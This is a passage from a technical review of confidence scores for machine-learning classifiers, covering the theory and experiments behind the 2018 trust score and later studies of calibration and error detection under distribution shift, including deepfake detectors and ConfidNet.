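$$C \left( n^{-1/(2D)} + (\log n)^{1/(2\beta)}\, k^{-1/(2\beta)} \right)$$

where C depends on the distribution. The first term comes from estimating how dense a region must be to belong to the set, and the second from finding the set once that level is known. If k grows at the best rate, the error shrinks roughly like the larger of $n^{-1/(2D)}$ and $n^{-1/(2\beta+D)}$.

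In high dimensions the first of these is larger, and halving it takes $4^D$ times as many examples. That factor is 1,024 for data with five features and about $10^{472}$ for MNIST's handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels. These figures come from an upper limit on the error, and the real error can shrink faster. But no method can guarantee a better rate than the $n^{-1/(2\beta+D)}$ part, apart from logarithmic factors, so a steep dependence on dimension is unavoidable in this setting.

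Theorem 2 avoids this problem when the data vary in fewer ways than they have features. Handwritten digits, for example, differ in slant, thickness and shape, but their pixels don't vary independently. Such data may lie on or near a smooth surface, called a manifold, of much lower dimension d. Jiang and colleagues proved that d then replaces D in the first term, and that the algorithm requires no information about the surface or its dimension.

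*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) lends some support to this picture. It reports dimension estimates for MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and several other image collections, all far below the number of pixels. Still, a low dimension doesn't make the problem easy. If d were 10, halving the first term would take about a million times as many examples.

Theorem 3 allows a share η of the examples to be noise, lying anywhere in the full space. The rate still depends only on d, provided α is larger than η. In the laboratory example, the stray is one of eleven examples of A, or 9.1%, just under the α of 10%.

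Because of this condition, the theorem gives no guarantee for noisy data when the filter is off, a common setting, since α is then zero. The theorems also require k to grow at least as fast as the logarithm of n. The experiments fix k at 10, so the second term does not shrink to zero as the number of examples grows.

### What Theorem 4 guarantees

Theorem 4 connects the trust score to the Bayes-optimal classifier, $h^*$, which always picks the class that is truly most probable for the input. It requires every class to meet the conditions of Theorem 3 and to have some chance of occurring. Its most important assumption is that relative closeness to a class indicates the likelier class. If $M_\ell$ is the true high-density set of class ℓ, then for every input x and every pair of classes i and j,

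$$\frac{d(x, M_i)}{d(x, M_j)} < 1-\gamma \;\Rightarrow\; P(y=i \mid x) > P(y=j \mid x)$$

The number γ is a safety margin. If γ is 0.2, class i must be more probable than class j whenever the distance to class i is less than 80% of the distance to class j.

To state the conclusion, write a for the distance from x to the true set of the predicted class, b for the distance to the true set of $\tilde h(x)$, and $\varepsilon_n$ for the largest Hausdorff error among the classes. With high probability, and for a large enough training set,

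$$\xi(h,x) < 1-\gamma-\frac{\varepsilon_n}{a+\varepsilon_n}\left(\frac{b}{a}+1\right) \;\Rightarrow\; h(x) \ne h^*(x)$$

$$\frac{1}{\xi(h,x)} < 1-\gamma-\frac{\varepsilon_n}{b+\varepsilon_n}\left(\frac{a}{b}+1\right) \;\Rightarrow\; h(x) = h^*(x)$$

So a low enough score means that the classifier disagrees with the Bayes-optimal one, and a high enough score means that it agrees. Both statements hold for all inputs and all classifiers at once. This follows because each estimated distance is off by at most $\varepsilon_n$, so a very low score is possible only if the true ratio b/a is below 1 − γ. Under the closeness assumption, the other class is then more probable than the predicted one. The same reasoning covers high scores, with the ratio reversed.

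With γ = 0.2 and no estimation error, scores below 0.8 would prove disagreement, scores above 1.25 would prove agreement, and scores in between would prove neither. Estimation error widens this gap. If $\varepsilon_n$ is 0.1 and an input's true distances are 1 from the predicted class and 2 from the other, the score must exceed 1.37 to prove agreement. If the distances are 0.1 and 0.2, it must exceed 3.3. The guarantee is therefore weakest for inputs close to both classes, where it is likely to be needed most. For real data, γ and the true high-density sets are unknown, so nobody can calculate these thresholds, and users have to choose one from past results.

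The closeness assumption can fail in ordinary situations. Suppose a blood test's results follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1 in healthy people, and around 5 with a standard deviation of 2 in people with a disease, and the two groups are equally common. With α = 0.1, the healthy high-density set runs from −0.16 to 0.16 and the diseased one from 1.7 to 8.3. A result of 0.6 is 0.44 from the healthy set and 1.11 from the diseased set, so even with perfect estimates of both sets, a diagnosis of "healthy" gets a trust score of about 2.5 and a diagnosis of disease only 0.4. But 0.6 is six standard deviations from the healthy average, and disease is nearly 300,000 times more probable. The trust score is misleading here because a ratio of distances doesn't account for one class being much more spread out than the other.

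Even when every assumption holds, a prediction that agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier can still be wrong. If the best possible accuracy for some group of inputs is 55%, a prediction with a very high trust score is wrong 45% of the time, and in a two-class problem a prediction with a very low score is right 45% of the time. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not guarantee that the score can predict misclassification. Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025) restate the theorem in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* and add that agreement helps to identify correct predictions if the Bayes-optimal classifier itself has a low error rate.

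This limit matters most for good classifiers. A Bayes-optimal classifier agrees with $h^*$ on every input, so the theorem can't distinguish predictions that are 55% likely to be correct from those that are 99% likely, whereas a well-estimated probability would.

### Experiments on small datasets

Jiang and colleagues first tested the score on five datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection of mostly small tables of data. They used three classifiers on each: a neural network, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) and logistic regression. They averaged the results over several runs, each time splitting the data at random into training and test halves. In the evaluation script that ISTI-CNR copied, the classifier and the trust score learn from the same half, so the trust score doesn't benefit from extra labels.

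Jiang et al. drew two curves for each confidence score. The first shows how well the score identifies trustworthy predictions. At the 80th percentile, for example, it gives the accuracy among the 20% of test predictions with the highest scores. It is a risk–coverage curve with accuracy in place of error. The second shows how well the score identifies suspicious predictions, and gives the share of wrong answers among the predictions with the lowest scores.

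The trust score had higher precision than the classifier's own confidence across the datasets and classifiers. Its precision also generally rose with the percentile, as it should for any score that ranks well. The precision of many competing scores did not, which surprised Jiang and colleagues. This result tests their claim that higher confidence need not mean the answer is more likely to be right, and it does so more directly than the papers they cite for that claim. They used uncalibrated confidence, but temperature scaling would not have changed the curves on a two-class problem.

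One competing score, the nearest-neighbour ratio, helps to explain where the gain comes from. It compares the distances to the closest and second-closest classes and does not use the classifier's prediction. In the laboratory example, after filtering, it rates the sample at 5.02 as an easy case because B is much nearer than A, even when the classifier predicts A. The trust score differs from the ratio only when the predicted class is not the nearest one. Since the trust score did better, those disagreements must have been informative.

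The results have some limits:

- Jiang and colleagues report curves and no single figure such as the AUROC, so readers have to judge the size of the gain from graphs.
- They left out calibration methods because these usually preserve the order of the scores, which is a weaker reason on datasets with more than two classes.
- They discuss two other ways of estimating uncertainty, ensembles of networks and a method based on dropout (switching off random parts of a network), but did not test the trust score against either.
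- They set the percentiles on the test data, which a reviewer for the conference found strange. This is harmless when comparing rankings, but a clinic has to choose its threshold before it sees the cases.

Another reviewer noticed that a score good enough at identifying errors could also be used to correct them. If more than half of the predictions with the lowest trust scores are wrong in a two-class problem, reversing all of them would make the classifier more accurate. A large gain from the trust score can therefore be a sign that the classifier has missed something that a simple comparison with neighbours picks up, and improving the classifier may be the better remedy.

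### The advantage shrinks as accuracy rises

Jiang and colleagues also trained networks to different levels of accuracy. The trust score continued to outperform the network's confidence, but by a smaller margin as accuracy rose.

Part of this follows arithmetically from high accuracy. If a classifier is right 98% of the time, a random choice of its predictions is also about 98% right. No score can beat that by more than two percentage points on the curve for trustworthy predictions, so the curves crowd together near the top. Suspicious predictions also become harder to find because there are fewer of them. Suppose a problem has two classes and a nearest-neighbour classifier is right 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to those of the main classifier. If the main classifier is right 80% of the time, it is wrong in 69% of their disagreements. If it is right 98% of the time, it is wrong in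 only 16% of them, so most disagreements are false alarms.

The theory gives another reason to expect the decline. The trust score is meant to detect disagreement with the Bayes-optimal classifier, and a better classifier disagrees with the Bayes-optimal one less often. A larger share of its remaining errors is then on inputs that are ambiguous even for the best possible classifier, and Theorem 4 does not cover how to find those errors.

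### Results on images

The evidence on images changed between versions of the paper. In the first, from May 2018, Jiang and colleagues reported that on MNIST the trust score consistently beat the alternatives, including separate networks they had trained to predict the classifier's errors. They reduced the images to 20 dimensions before measuring distances, using principal component analysis, a standard method for summarising many features in a few. They varied the training settings to get networks of different accuracy, and the trust score's lead was widest for the less accurate ones.

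The first version also included a test on ImageNet. Jiang and colleagues built the score from 10,000 photographs in 20 of the dataset's 1,000 classes and tested it on 4,000 others from the same classes. The classifier was Inception v3, a deep network, and they measured distances between its internal features at several depths. The score generally worked better with features from deeper layers, which are closer to the network's output. Jiang and colleagues suggested that early layers respond to simple features such as edges, while later layers combine these in ways that are more useful for judging a prediction.

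Jiang and colleagues dropped the ImageNet test from the version they published that autumn, and their conclusions about images were much more modest. They tested convolutional networks, the usual design for images at the time, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The trust score gave little or no improvement over the networks' own confidence, and the result on CIFAR-100 was essentially negative.

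The final paper's evidence therefore supports the trust score for data with few features and gives little reason to use it on images. Seldon similarly says the score works best in low to medium dimensions, and suggests reducing the dimension of images first. Readers who know only the paper's first version could easily form a more favourable view of the score.

The weak results on images have at least two plausible explanations. Distances between raw images are a poor guide to meaning, since moving a digit a few pixels changes many pixel values but not the digit. Distances between a network's deepest features avoid that problem, but they may add little because the network computes its confidence from the same features. The second explanation fits later measurements by Perez-Lebel and colleagues, who found almost no grouping loss on familiar photographs. A second score may therefore have had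 little to add, although their method could have missed some grouping loss.

### Why the results don't extend to shifted data

In their introduction, Jiang and colleagues name monitoring for distribution shift as one use of the trust score. A falling score could warn a clinic that its classifier has become less useful since launch. The idea is reasonable, but the paper doesn't test it on shifted data. All of its experiments, including those in the appendix, use training and test examples from the same source.

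The laboratory example shows how monitoring could succeed while the trust score fails to find errors. Suppose the classifier predicts A for measurements below 2.7 and B for those above, and the trust score uses the filtered examples. The laboratory then buys a new instrument that adds 4.4 to every measurement.

| Sample | Measurement | Prediction | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, old instrument | 0.63 | A (right) | 127 |
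| Class B, old instrument | 5.03 | B (right) | about 200 |
| Class A, new instrument | 5.03 | B (wrong) | about 200 |
| Class B, new instrument | 9.43 | B (right) | 2.1 |
| Unknown class, old instrument | 20 | B (wrong) | 1.3 |

With the new instrument, the scores for class B drop sharply enough that anyone watching them would notice a change, but those predictions are still right. The wrong predictions, on samples of class A, keep scores of about 200 because the new measurements fall in the middle of the old class B measurements. A laboratory that reviewed the cases with the lowest scores would check only correct predictions.

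The sample from an unknown class gets a much lower score than the familiar samples, which is what the laboratory needs. But its score is still above 1, so a rule that flags a prediction only when another class is nearer than the predicted one would miss it. As an input moves further from all the training data, its distances to the different classes become nearly equal and its score approaches 1. An ambiguous input halfway between two known classes also gets a score of 1. The ratio doesn't record how far away the input is, so it can't separate these two cases.

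Theorem 4 holds for every input, not just typical ones, only because it assumes that relative closeness indicates the likelier class at every possible input, including those far from any training example. The training data can't confirm this in regions where there are no examples. The assumption is false for the data from the new instrument, so the theorem doesn't cover this shift. A measurement of 5.03 is much closer to the old class B, but some samples with that measurement now belong to class A. The score may still indicate agreement with the Bayes-optimal classifier for the old data, but that classifier is no longer the best one for the new data.

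A milder kind of shift changes how often each input occurs but leaves the class probabilities at each input the same. *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift* (Kpotufe and Martinet, 2018) studies classification under this kind of shift. In its results, the value of labelled examples from the new distribution depends on the transfer exponent, which describes how poorly the old data cover the places where new inputs fall. Theorem 4 has no transfer exponent because the closeness assumption makes up for any gaps in the training data's coverage.

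Even if that assumption held everywhere, a mild shift could raise the error rate among predictions with high trust scores. This happens if the new data contain more of the inputs on which the best possible accuracy is 55%, even though every one of those predictions may agree with the Bayes-optimal classifier. The guarantee is useless under new-class shift. The Bayes-optimal classifier must also choose one of the known classes, so a prediction that agrees with it on an input from a new class is still wrong.

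## 2019 onward: calibration measured on shifted data

Jiang and colleagues tested the trust score only on data similar to the training data. A year later, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) reported the first large comparison of confidence scores on shifted data. It compared seven methods, mainly on calibration, as the test data moved further from the training data.

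### The 2019 comparison

For images, Ovadia and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on damaged copies of the test photographs. They applied 16 kinds of damage, such as blur, at five strengths each, for a total of 80 damaged test sets per dataset. For advertising, they predicted clicks from 37 million records released by the company Criteo. They imitated categories that appear and disappear over time by replacing entries with random ones, and strengthened the shift by replacing more entries. These are covariate shifts, because every photograph or record still has a correct answer among the known classes.

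They also tested new-class shift. They trained a text classifier on ten online discussion groups and ran it on posts from ten others, and they ran the CIFAR-10 networks on photographs of house numbers.

The seven methods were:

- the maximum softmax probability with no correction
- temperature scaling, with the temperature fitted on ordinary held-out data
- dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during prediction and averages many such predictions
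- an ensemble, which averages the probabilities of ten networks trained from different random starting points
- variational inference, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight and averages predictions over draws from it
- two cheaper versions of dropout and variational inference that add randomness only in the last layer

The table gives the ECE of five of them on shifted data. The median is the ECE on a typical shifted test set, and a quarter of the sets had an ECE above the upper quartile.

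| Method | CIFAR-10: median, upper quartile | ImageNet: median, upper quartile | Criteo: median, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.127, 0.288 | 0.102, 0.164 | 0.097, 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049, 0.180 | 0.072, 0.129 | 0.113, 0.149 |
| Dropout | 0.034, 0.174 | 0.043, 0.109 | 0.085, 0.116 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.136, 0.292 | 0.071, 0.123 | 0.100, 0.136 |
| Ensemble | 0.037, 0.110 | 0.032, 0.053 | 0.100, 0.141 |

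Temperature scaling worked well on ordinary and mildly damaged photographs, but its ECE rose steeply as the damage grew. The ECE was at most 0.022 on the least affected quarter of the CIFAR-10 sets and at least 0.180 on the most affected quarter. Temperature scaling was still better than no correction on both image datasets, but slightly worse on the advertising data.

Ensembles performed best on badly damaged photographs. Single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated than the originals, so size alone doesn't explain the ensembles' advantage. Five networks gave most of the benefit of ten, though they took five times as much computation to train and run as one. On the advertising data, ensembles had the best Brier score at most strengths of shift, but their ECE was average and dropout had the lowest. Variational inference did best on rotated and displaced MNIST digits,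 but Ovadia and colleagues found it hard to make work on larger problems. They concluded that good calibration on ordinary data doesn't usually carry over to shifted data, whichever method produces it.

### Why a fixed correction stops working

Fitting a temperature amounts to estimating how often a network is right at each level of its raw outputs. The temperature then stays fixed, even if the relationship between raw outputs and accuracy changes.

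Suppose a clinic's network classifies scans into two classes, and for some scans its raw outputs differ by 4, which the softmax converts to a confidence of 0.98. On held-out scans from the old scanner, these predictions are right 88% of the time, and dividing the outputs by a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence to 0.88. The clinic then buys a scanner that produces blurrier images, on which predictions with a gap of 4 are right 70% of the time. The corrected confidence is still 0.88, because it depends only on the gap and the temperature. A temperature of about 4.7 would lower it to 0.70, but finding that temperature requires labelled scans from the new scanner.

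Some shifts leave calibration intact. If the new scanner produces more scans with small gaps but accuracy at each gap stays the same, average confidence falls along with accuracy. Calibration fails when accuracy at a given score changes.

Grouping loss, the spread of true chances among predictions with the same score, makes this more likely. In the earlier example, half of the predictions scored 0.90 had a true chance of being right of 1.0, and the other half had 0.8. If the new data contain only the harder inputs, accuracy among predictions scored 0.90 falls to 80%, even though no input has become harder. A score with no grouping loss would stay calibrated under a shift like this, which changes only how often each input occurs.

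An ensemble can become less confident on shifted data even when each of its networks stays confident. Suppose all ten networks give 0.95 to "cat" for an ordinary photograph, but for a damaged one, five give 0.95 to "cat" and five give 0.95 to "dog". The averaged probability of "cat" falls from 0.95 to about 0.5. Temperature scaling any one of these networks wouldn't produce this drop, because that network is equally confident about both photographs. Averaging helps only if the networks disagree, so it doesn't correct a mistake that they all make.

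### The same calibration error with different rankings

Jiang and colleagues argued in 2018 that even a calibrated score may rank predictions unreliably. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues treated good calibration as a guide to when to trust an output, and tested whether it survives a shift in the data. Their main finding was that it often doesn't. This doesn't establish whether right predictions still score higher than wrong ones, because ECE doesn't measure that.

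After relabelling, Model B is calibrated and gives 500 predictions a confidence of 0.96 and another 500 a confidence of 0.64. The table shows three shifts that each reduce its overall accuracy from 80% to 55% without changing these confidences. The last column assumes that the clinic accepts the 500 predictions with the higher confidence.

| Accuracy at 0.96 | Accuracy at 0.64 | ECE | Error-detection AUROC | Errors among the 500 accepted |
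|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% (before the shift) | 64% (before the shift) | 0 | 0.75 | 20 |
| 70% | 40% | 0.25 | 0.65 | 150 |
| 55% | 55% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 225 |
| 46% | 64% | 0.25 | 0.41 | 270 |

When accuracy falls to 70% in the more confident half and 40% in the less confident half, the score is badly overconfident but still useful for choosing which cases to review. When both fall to 55%, it's no better than choosing cases at random. When they fall to 46% and 64%, the clinic would do better to review the more confident half. The ECE is 0.25 each time because, when no group is underconfident, it equals average confidence minus overall accuracy, regardless of which predictions are wrong.

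The last row also shows that once a shift has broken the calibration, nothing keeps the AUROC from falling below 0.5.

Because calibration alone isn't enough, Ovadia and colleagues also reported the Brier score. It differs across the three shifts, at 0.288, 0.336 and 0.364, but doesn't show whether calibration or refinement got worse. On the advertising data, they split the score into these two components and found that most of the deterioration came from calibration, which anyone with labels for the shifted data could have repaired.

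Ovadia et al. (2019) came closest to measuring ranking when they plotted the accuracy of predictions whose confidence exceeded each threshold. On damaged photographs, ensembles and dropout were more accurate than the other methods at high confidence. In a test that mixed DNA sequences from known and unknown bacteria, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time when its confidence was 0.9 or more.

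These graphs of accuracy above each confidence threshold only partly measure how well a method ranks its predictions. If a method lowers all its confidences without changing their order, fewer predictions pass a threshold of 0.9, and those that do will usually be more accurate, so the curve rises even though the ranking is the same. Ovadia and colleagues also plotted how many predictions pass each threshold, and a reader needs both graphs to compare methods fairly. Later benchmarks measure error detection under shift directly.

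### Newer models and methods

One early remedy was to change the data used for fitting the correction. *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios* (2020) confirmed that networks stay overconfident under shift after standard recalibration. Its method alters the held-out images before fitting, and this gave much better calibration on shifted images. The benefit depends on how well the alterations match the shift that the model later meets, as Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*

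Roschewitz and colleagues tested whether calibration methods developed on artificially damaged images also work on real shifts. They trained 420 models for eight tasks, with shifts such as a different mammography scanner, tissue slides with different staining and wildlife cameras in new places. For single models, the most reliable remedy was to add unrelated photographs of textures to the images used for fitting the correction, about one for every ten ordinary images. Plain temperature scaling with these extra photographs did at least as well as a method designed for shifted data.

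The improvement often came with worse calibration on ordinary data. Temperature scaling fits only one number, so using the texture photographs to change confidence on shifted images also changes it on ordinary ones.

They also tested a method that adjusts the temperature for each image according to its distance from training examples in the network's internal features. The trust score uses similar information. Calibration improved substantially on mammograms, worsened on tissue slides for some combinations, and changed little on several other tasks.

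Ensembles of models that started from foundation models, large networks already trained on broad collections of data, gave the best results under shift. On shifted data, calibrating each member before averaging worked better than calibrating the finished ensemble. The reverse was true on ordinary data. Texture photographs often made ensembles worse.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that the newer networks ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs, whereas the networks of 2017 were overconfident. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer.

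As damage to the photographs increased, the newer networks' accuracy fell but their ECE improved. Shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which makes an overconfident network worse calibrated and can bring an underconfident one closer to calibration. An improving ECE here doesn't mean that the network's confidence has become better at distinguishing correct predictions from mistakes.

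Recalibration can make calibration worse under distribution shift. Suppose a network assigns a confidence of 0.88 to a set of predictions, 95% of which are right, and temperature scaling raises that confidence to 0.95. If a shift then lowers their accuracy to 88%, the original confidence would have been exact and the new one is too high. Something like this happened to EVA, whose ECE rose with temperature scaling by 0.018 at the fourth of five levels of damage and by 0.034 at the fifth.

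The newer networks still had lower ECE than the older ones under severe shift, even after recalibration. But when Hekler and colleagues adapted several networks, including ConvNeXt and BEiT, to classify skin lesions, ECE again rose with the error rate on damaged images. They suspect the robustness on ImageNet came from extensive training on similar photographs rather than from the networks' design.

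Other researchers have tried to prevent overconfidence during training. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, observed that calibration is often best early in training and then deteriorates while accuracy barely improves. Their method saves a copy of the early network and penalises the final one if its predictions differ too much from the copy's. With a 50-layer network, it reduced ECE on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs from 0.034 to 0.005. On damaged photographs, it had lower ECE than most competing methods at every level of damage.

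Calibration improved greatly, but recognition of new classes improved only slightly. The AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 photographs from those in another collection, Tiny-ImageNet, rose from 0.884 to 0.893.

### When accuracy falls and confidence doesn't

Most of these experiments damage the image, which usually lowers confidence to some extent. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, studied a shift in which the images look normal. They trained networks to recognise broad categories from some subtypes and tested them on others. For example, a network might learn "vehicle" from aeroplanes and cars and then have to classify a ship.

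On 25 broad ImageNet categories, a 50-layer network's accuracy fell from 91% on familiar subtypes to 61% on unfamiliar ones. Its average confidence fell only from 93% to 82%, so its ECE rose from 0.025 to 0.217. Su and colleagues then damaged photographs of familiar subtypes until accuracy fell by the same amount. Across four datasets, the damage reduced confidence by an average of 17 percentage points, compared with 10 for the unfamiliar subtypes. Good results on damaged photographs may therefore overstate how well calibrated a model will be on unfamiliar subtypes of known classes.

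They started these networks from random weights. Starting from a network already trained on ImageNet reduced the overconfidence, and so did recalibrating on familiar subtypes, but neither removed it.

In all of Su and colleagues' results, ECE was close to average confidence minus accuracy, and in that case it does not measure ranking. They measured ranking separately and found that it had worsened too. The error-detection AUROC fell by 0.15 to 0.18 on most datasets and by 0.05 on a collection of plant and animal species, where accuracy also fell least. AURC at least doubled, but part of that increase reflects lower accuracy.

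Calibration on ordinary data can also be a poor guide for choosing models that classify satellite images. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) compared 16 image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features. They kept each encoder fixed and trained a small classifier on its features. On two datasets where all encoders received the same colour images, average ECE was 0.023 for encoders trained on satellite or aerial pictures and 0.024 for those trained on everyday photographs. Under simulated cloud of medium severity, it rose to 0.44 and 0.25 respectively. The satellite encoders' features changed less under cloud but lost just as much of the information needed for the task, which may be why confidence stayed high.

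Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles could make up for the loss. A third method, based on Gaussian processes, roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images. The poor result for ensembles seems to conflict with the findings of Ovadia and colleagues and of Roschewitz and colleagues. One likely reason is that the members of these ensembles shared a fixed encoder. If cloud removes information from the shared features, every member loses it, so their predictions are less likely to differ. The weak performance of last-layer dropout on CIFAR-10 in 2019 fits this explanation. Even so, *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) found that averaging several networks doesn't reliably correct calibration on damaged street scenes, where a network has to label every pixel.

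### Deepfake detectors

The clearest recent evidence that calibration and usefulness do not always go together under distribution shift comes from programs that detect faked images of faces. In *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, Biswas (2026) tested three detectors on fakes from about 20 generators. The paper's "trust score" is a recalibrated probability that an image is fake, unrelated to Jiang et al.'s 2018 distance ratio.

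Biswas recalibrated the detectors in two ways. The first used labelled images from the same generator as the test images. The second fitted a single correction on six familiar generators and applied it unchanged to all the others, to imitate real use, where nobody has labels for a new generator. The table shows one detector's results on four generators. AUC is the chance that the detector gives a random fake image a higher score than a random real one.

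| Generator | AUC, fake against real | ECE, no correction | ECE, labels from this generator | ECE, fixed correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blendface (familiar) | 0.94 | 0.081 | 0.017 | 0.040 |
| ddim | 0.77 | 0.197 | 0.018 | 0.180 |
| DiT | 0.52 | 0.475 | 0.015 | 0.432 |
| pixart | 0.43 | 0.580 | 0.024 | 0.514 |

With labels from the right generator, calibration brought the ECE to between 0.008 and 0.060 for every combination of detector and generator, and about 100 labelled images were enough to get close to this. But the detector was no better than guessing on fakes from DiT and slightly worse than guessing on those from pixart, and calibration didn't change that. About 83% of the test images were fake, so giving every image a score of 0.83 would have been as calibrated and as useless as Model A's scores. When Biswas split the Brier score, the calibration part was small for both good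 and bad detectors, while the part that reflects how well the scores separate fake from real images improved with the AUC.

The fixed correction failed where the detector was weak. Its average ECE was 0.033 on generators with an AUC above 0.85 and 0.451 on those with an AUC below 0.60. A score that meant "almost certainly fake" for familiar generators no longer did for unfamiliar ones, which is the same mechanism as in the clinic example.

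An earlier version of the paper reported that weak detectors stay badly calibrated even with the right labels. Biswas traced this to an error in calculating ECE. The software sorted predictions into bins of equal size, and when many predictions had the same score, it filled the bins in the order of the data file. Because the file listed real and fake images separately, most bins held only one kind of image. For a constant score, the software calculated an ECE of 0.268 when the correct value was 0.008. Other studies could have the same problem if their recalibrated scores contain many ties.

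Biswas also found that the average uncertainty in a detector's probabilities over a batch of unlabeled images identified the generators on which the fixed correction had a high ECE, with an AUROC of 0.99. Jiang and colleagues had proposed using the trust score for similar monitoring, but Biswas's method works on whole batches and doesn't show which images the detector got wrong.

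## 2019 to 2025: the trust score retested on images, medical scans and unfamiliar inputs

Ovadia and colleagues left the trust score out of their 2019 comparison. Evidence about its performance under distribution shift comes from smaller studies, most of which used it as a baseline for a new method. Some also retested it on data where training and test examples came from the same source, and found that it often no longer outperformed the maximum softmax probability.

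### Ordinary photographs

In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) compared the trust score with the maximum softmax probability, dropout and their own method, ConfidNet. They ran the code that Jiang and colleagues had released and used the 2018 paper's network designs for MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR. They also added a simpler network for MNIST and one that labels every pixel of road scenes from the CamVid dataset.

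Their main measure, AUPR-Error, is the area under a precision–recall curve for errors. Precision is the share of flagged predictions that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong predictions that are flagged. The area averages precision over all levels of recall, so higher is better. Flagging at random gives an area equal to the error rate, so the figures can be compared within a row but not between rows. Each cell gives AUPR-Error in per cent, then the error-detection AUROC.

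| Data and network | Maximum softmax | Dropout | Trust score | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 37.70, 0.971 | 38.22, 0.972 | 52.18, 0.975 | 57.37, 0.978 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 35.05, 0.986 | 38.50, 0.987 | 35.88, 0.982 | 45.89, 0.988 |
| SVHN, small convolutional | 48.18, 0.932 | 43.87, 0.929 | 43.32, 0.922 | 50.72, 0.934 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 45.36, 0.915 | 46.40, 0.921 | 38.10, 0.885 | 49.94, 0.921 |
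| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 71.99, 0.857 | 72.59, 0.861 | 66.82, 0.842 | 73.68, 0.863 |
| CamVid, SegNet | 48.53, 0.844 | 49.35, 0.846 | 20.42, 0.683 | 50.51, 0.850 |

The trust score helped a lot with the simplest network. With the convolutional network on the same digits, its AUPR-Error was about level with the softmax baseline, and its AUROC was lower. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of the correct predictions, the trust score also accepted 10% of the errors, compared with 5.6% for the softmax. On the harder photographs, it was worse than the softmax on every measure. This is less favourable than what Jiang and colleagues had reported for the same kinds of network, which was little or no improvement on SVHN and CIFAR-10.

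The CamVid result deserves less weight because the trust score had far fewer examples to compare with than it is meant to have. Every training pixel is a potential neighbour, which made the search so slow that Corbière and colleagues kept only a small random share of the pixels in each image.

### What ConfidNet learns to predict

Suppose a network gives a photograph a probability of 0.6 for "cat", 0.3 for "dog" and 0.1 for "fox". The maximum softmax probability is 0.6 whichever animal the photograph shows. Corbière and colleagues wanted a score closer to the true class probability, the probability the network gives to the right answer. This is 0.6 if the animal is a cat and 0.3 if it is a dog.

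If the model assigns the true class a probability above 1/2, no other class can exceed it, so the prediction is right. If it assigns the true class less than 1/K, where K is the number of classes, some other class must have more than 1/K, so the prediction is wrong. Between these limits a prediction can be right or wrong, but Corbière and colleagues found that in practice the true-class probabilities of right and wrong predictions overlap very little.

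The true class of a new image is unknown, so ConfidNet estimates the probability that the classifier gives to that class. This small five-layer network takes the classifier's internal features as input and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared difference between that number and the true class probability on labelled images, and leaves the classifier unchanged. A second stage of training also adjusts ConfidNet's own copy of the classifier's earlier layers.

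ConfidNet had the best AUPR-Error in all six tests, though on CIFAR-100 it beat the softmax by less than two points. It needs to learn from the classifier's errors, and an accurate classifier makes few. When Corbière and colleagues trained it on a held-out tenth of the data instead of the training set, AUPR-Error for the simplest MNIST network fell from 57% to 33%. On CIFAR-100, where the classifier got 96% of its training images right but only 66% of the held-out ones, changing the data made almost no difference.

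### Why distances lose meaning in high dimensions

Corbière and colleagues suggest that the trust score fell behind on harder images because nearest-neighbour distances become less informative as the number of features grows, but they did not test this explanation.

Suppose that, in the features that matter, an input lies 1 from the nearest example of the predicted class and 3 from the nearest example of another class. The trust score is 3. Now add many features that have nothing to do with the class, and suppose they add 100 to both squared distances. The score becomes

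$$\frac{\sqrt{3^2+100}}{\sqrt{1^2+100}} \approx 1.04$$

The amount that irrelevant features add varies from one example to the next. If it were constant, the scores would bunch together but mostly keep their order. But if it is 110 for the predicted class and 100 for the other, the score is $\sqrt{109}/\sqrt{111}$, or 0.99, and a sound prediction looks suspicious.

Distances between random points generally bunch more tightly around their average as the number of features, D, grows. For independent, normally distributed features, they typically differ from the average by a fraction of about $1/\sqrt{2D}$. That fraction is 50% for two features but only 2.5% for 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST digit. Real pixels are far from independent, so distances between images bunch less than this formula implies.

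Dimension is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the trust score beat the maximum softmax probability in a later test on the same datasets. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Birds of a Feather Trust Together*, reported AUROCs of 0.870 against 0.837 on CIFAR-10 and 0.964 against 0.905 on MNIST. Their classifiers were probably weaker than those in Corbière and colleagues' test. On CIFAR-10, their softmax baseline's area under the precision–recall curve for correct predictions, which rises with accuracy, was 95%, compared with 99% in the earlier test. That would fit the 2018 finding that the trust score's advantage shrinks as the classifier improves.

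### Small tables of data

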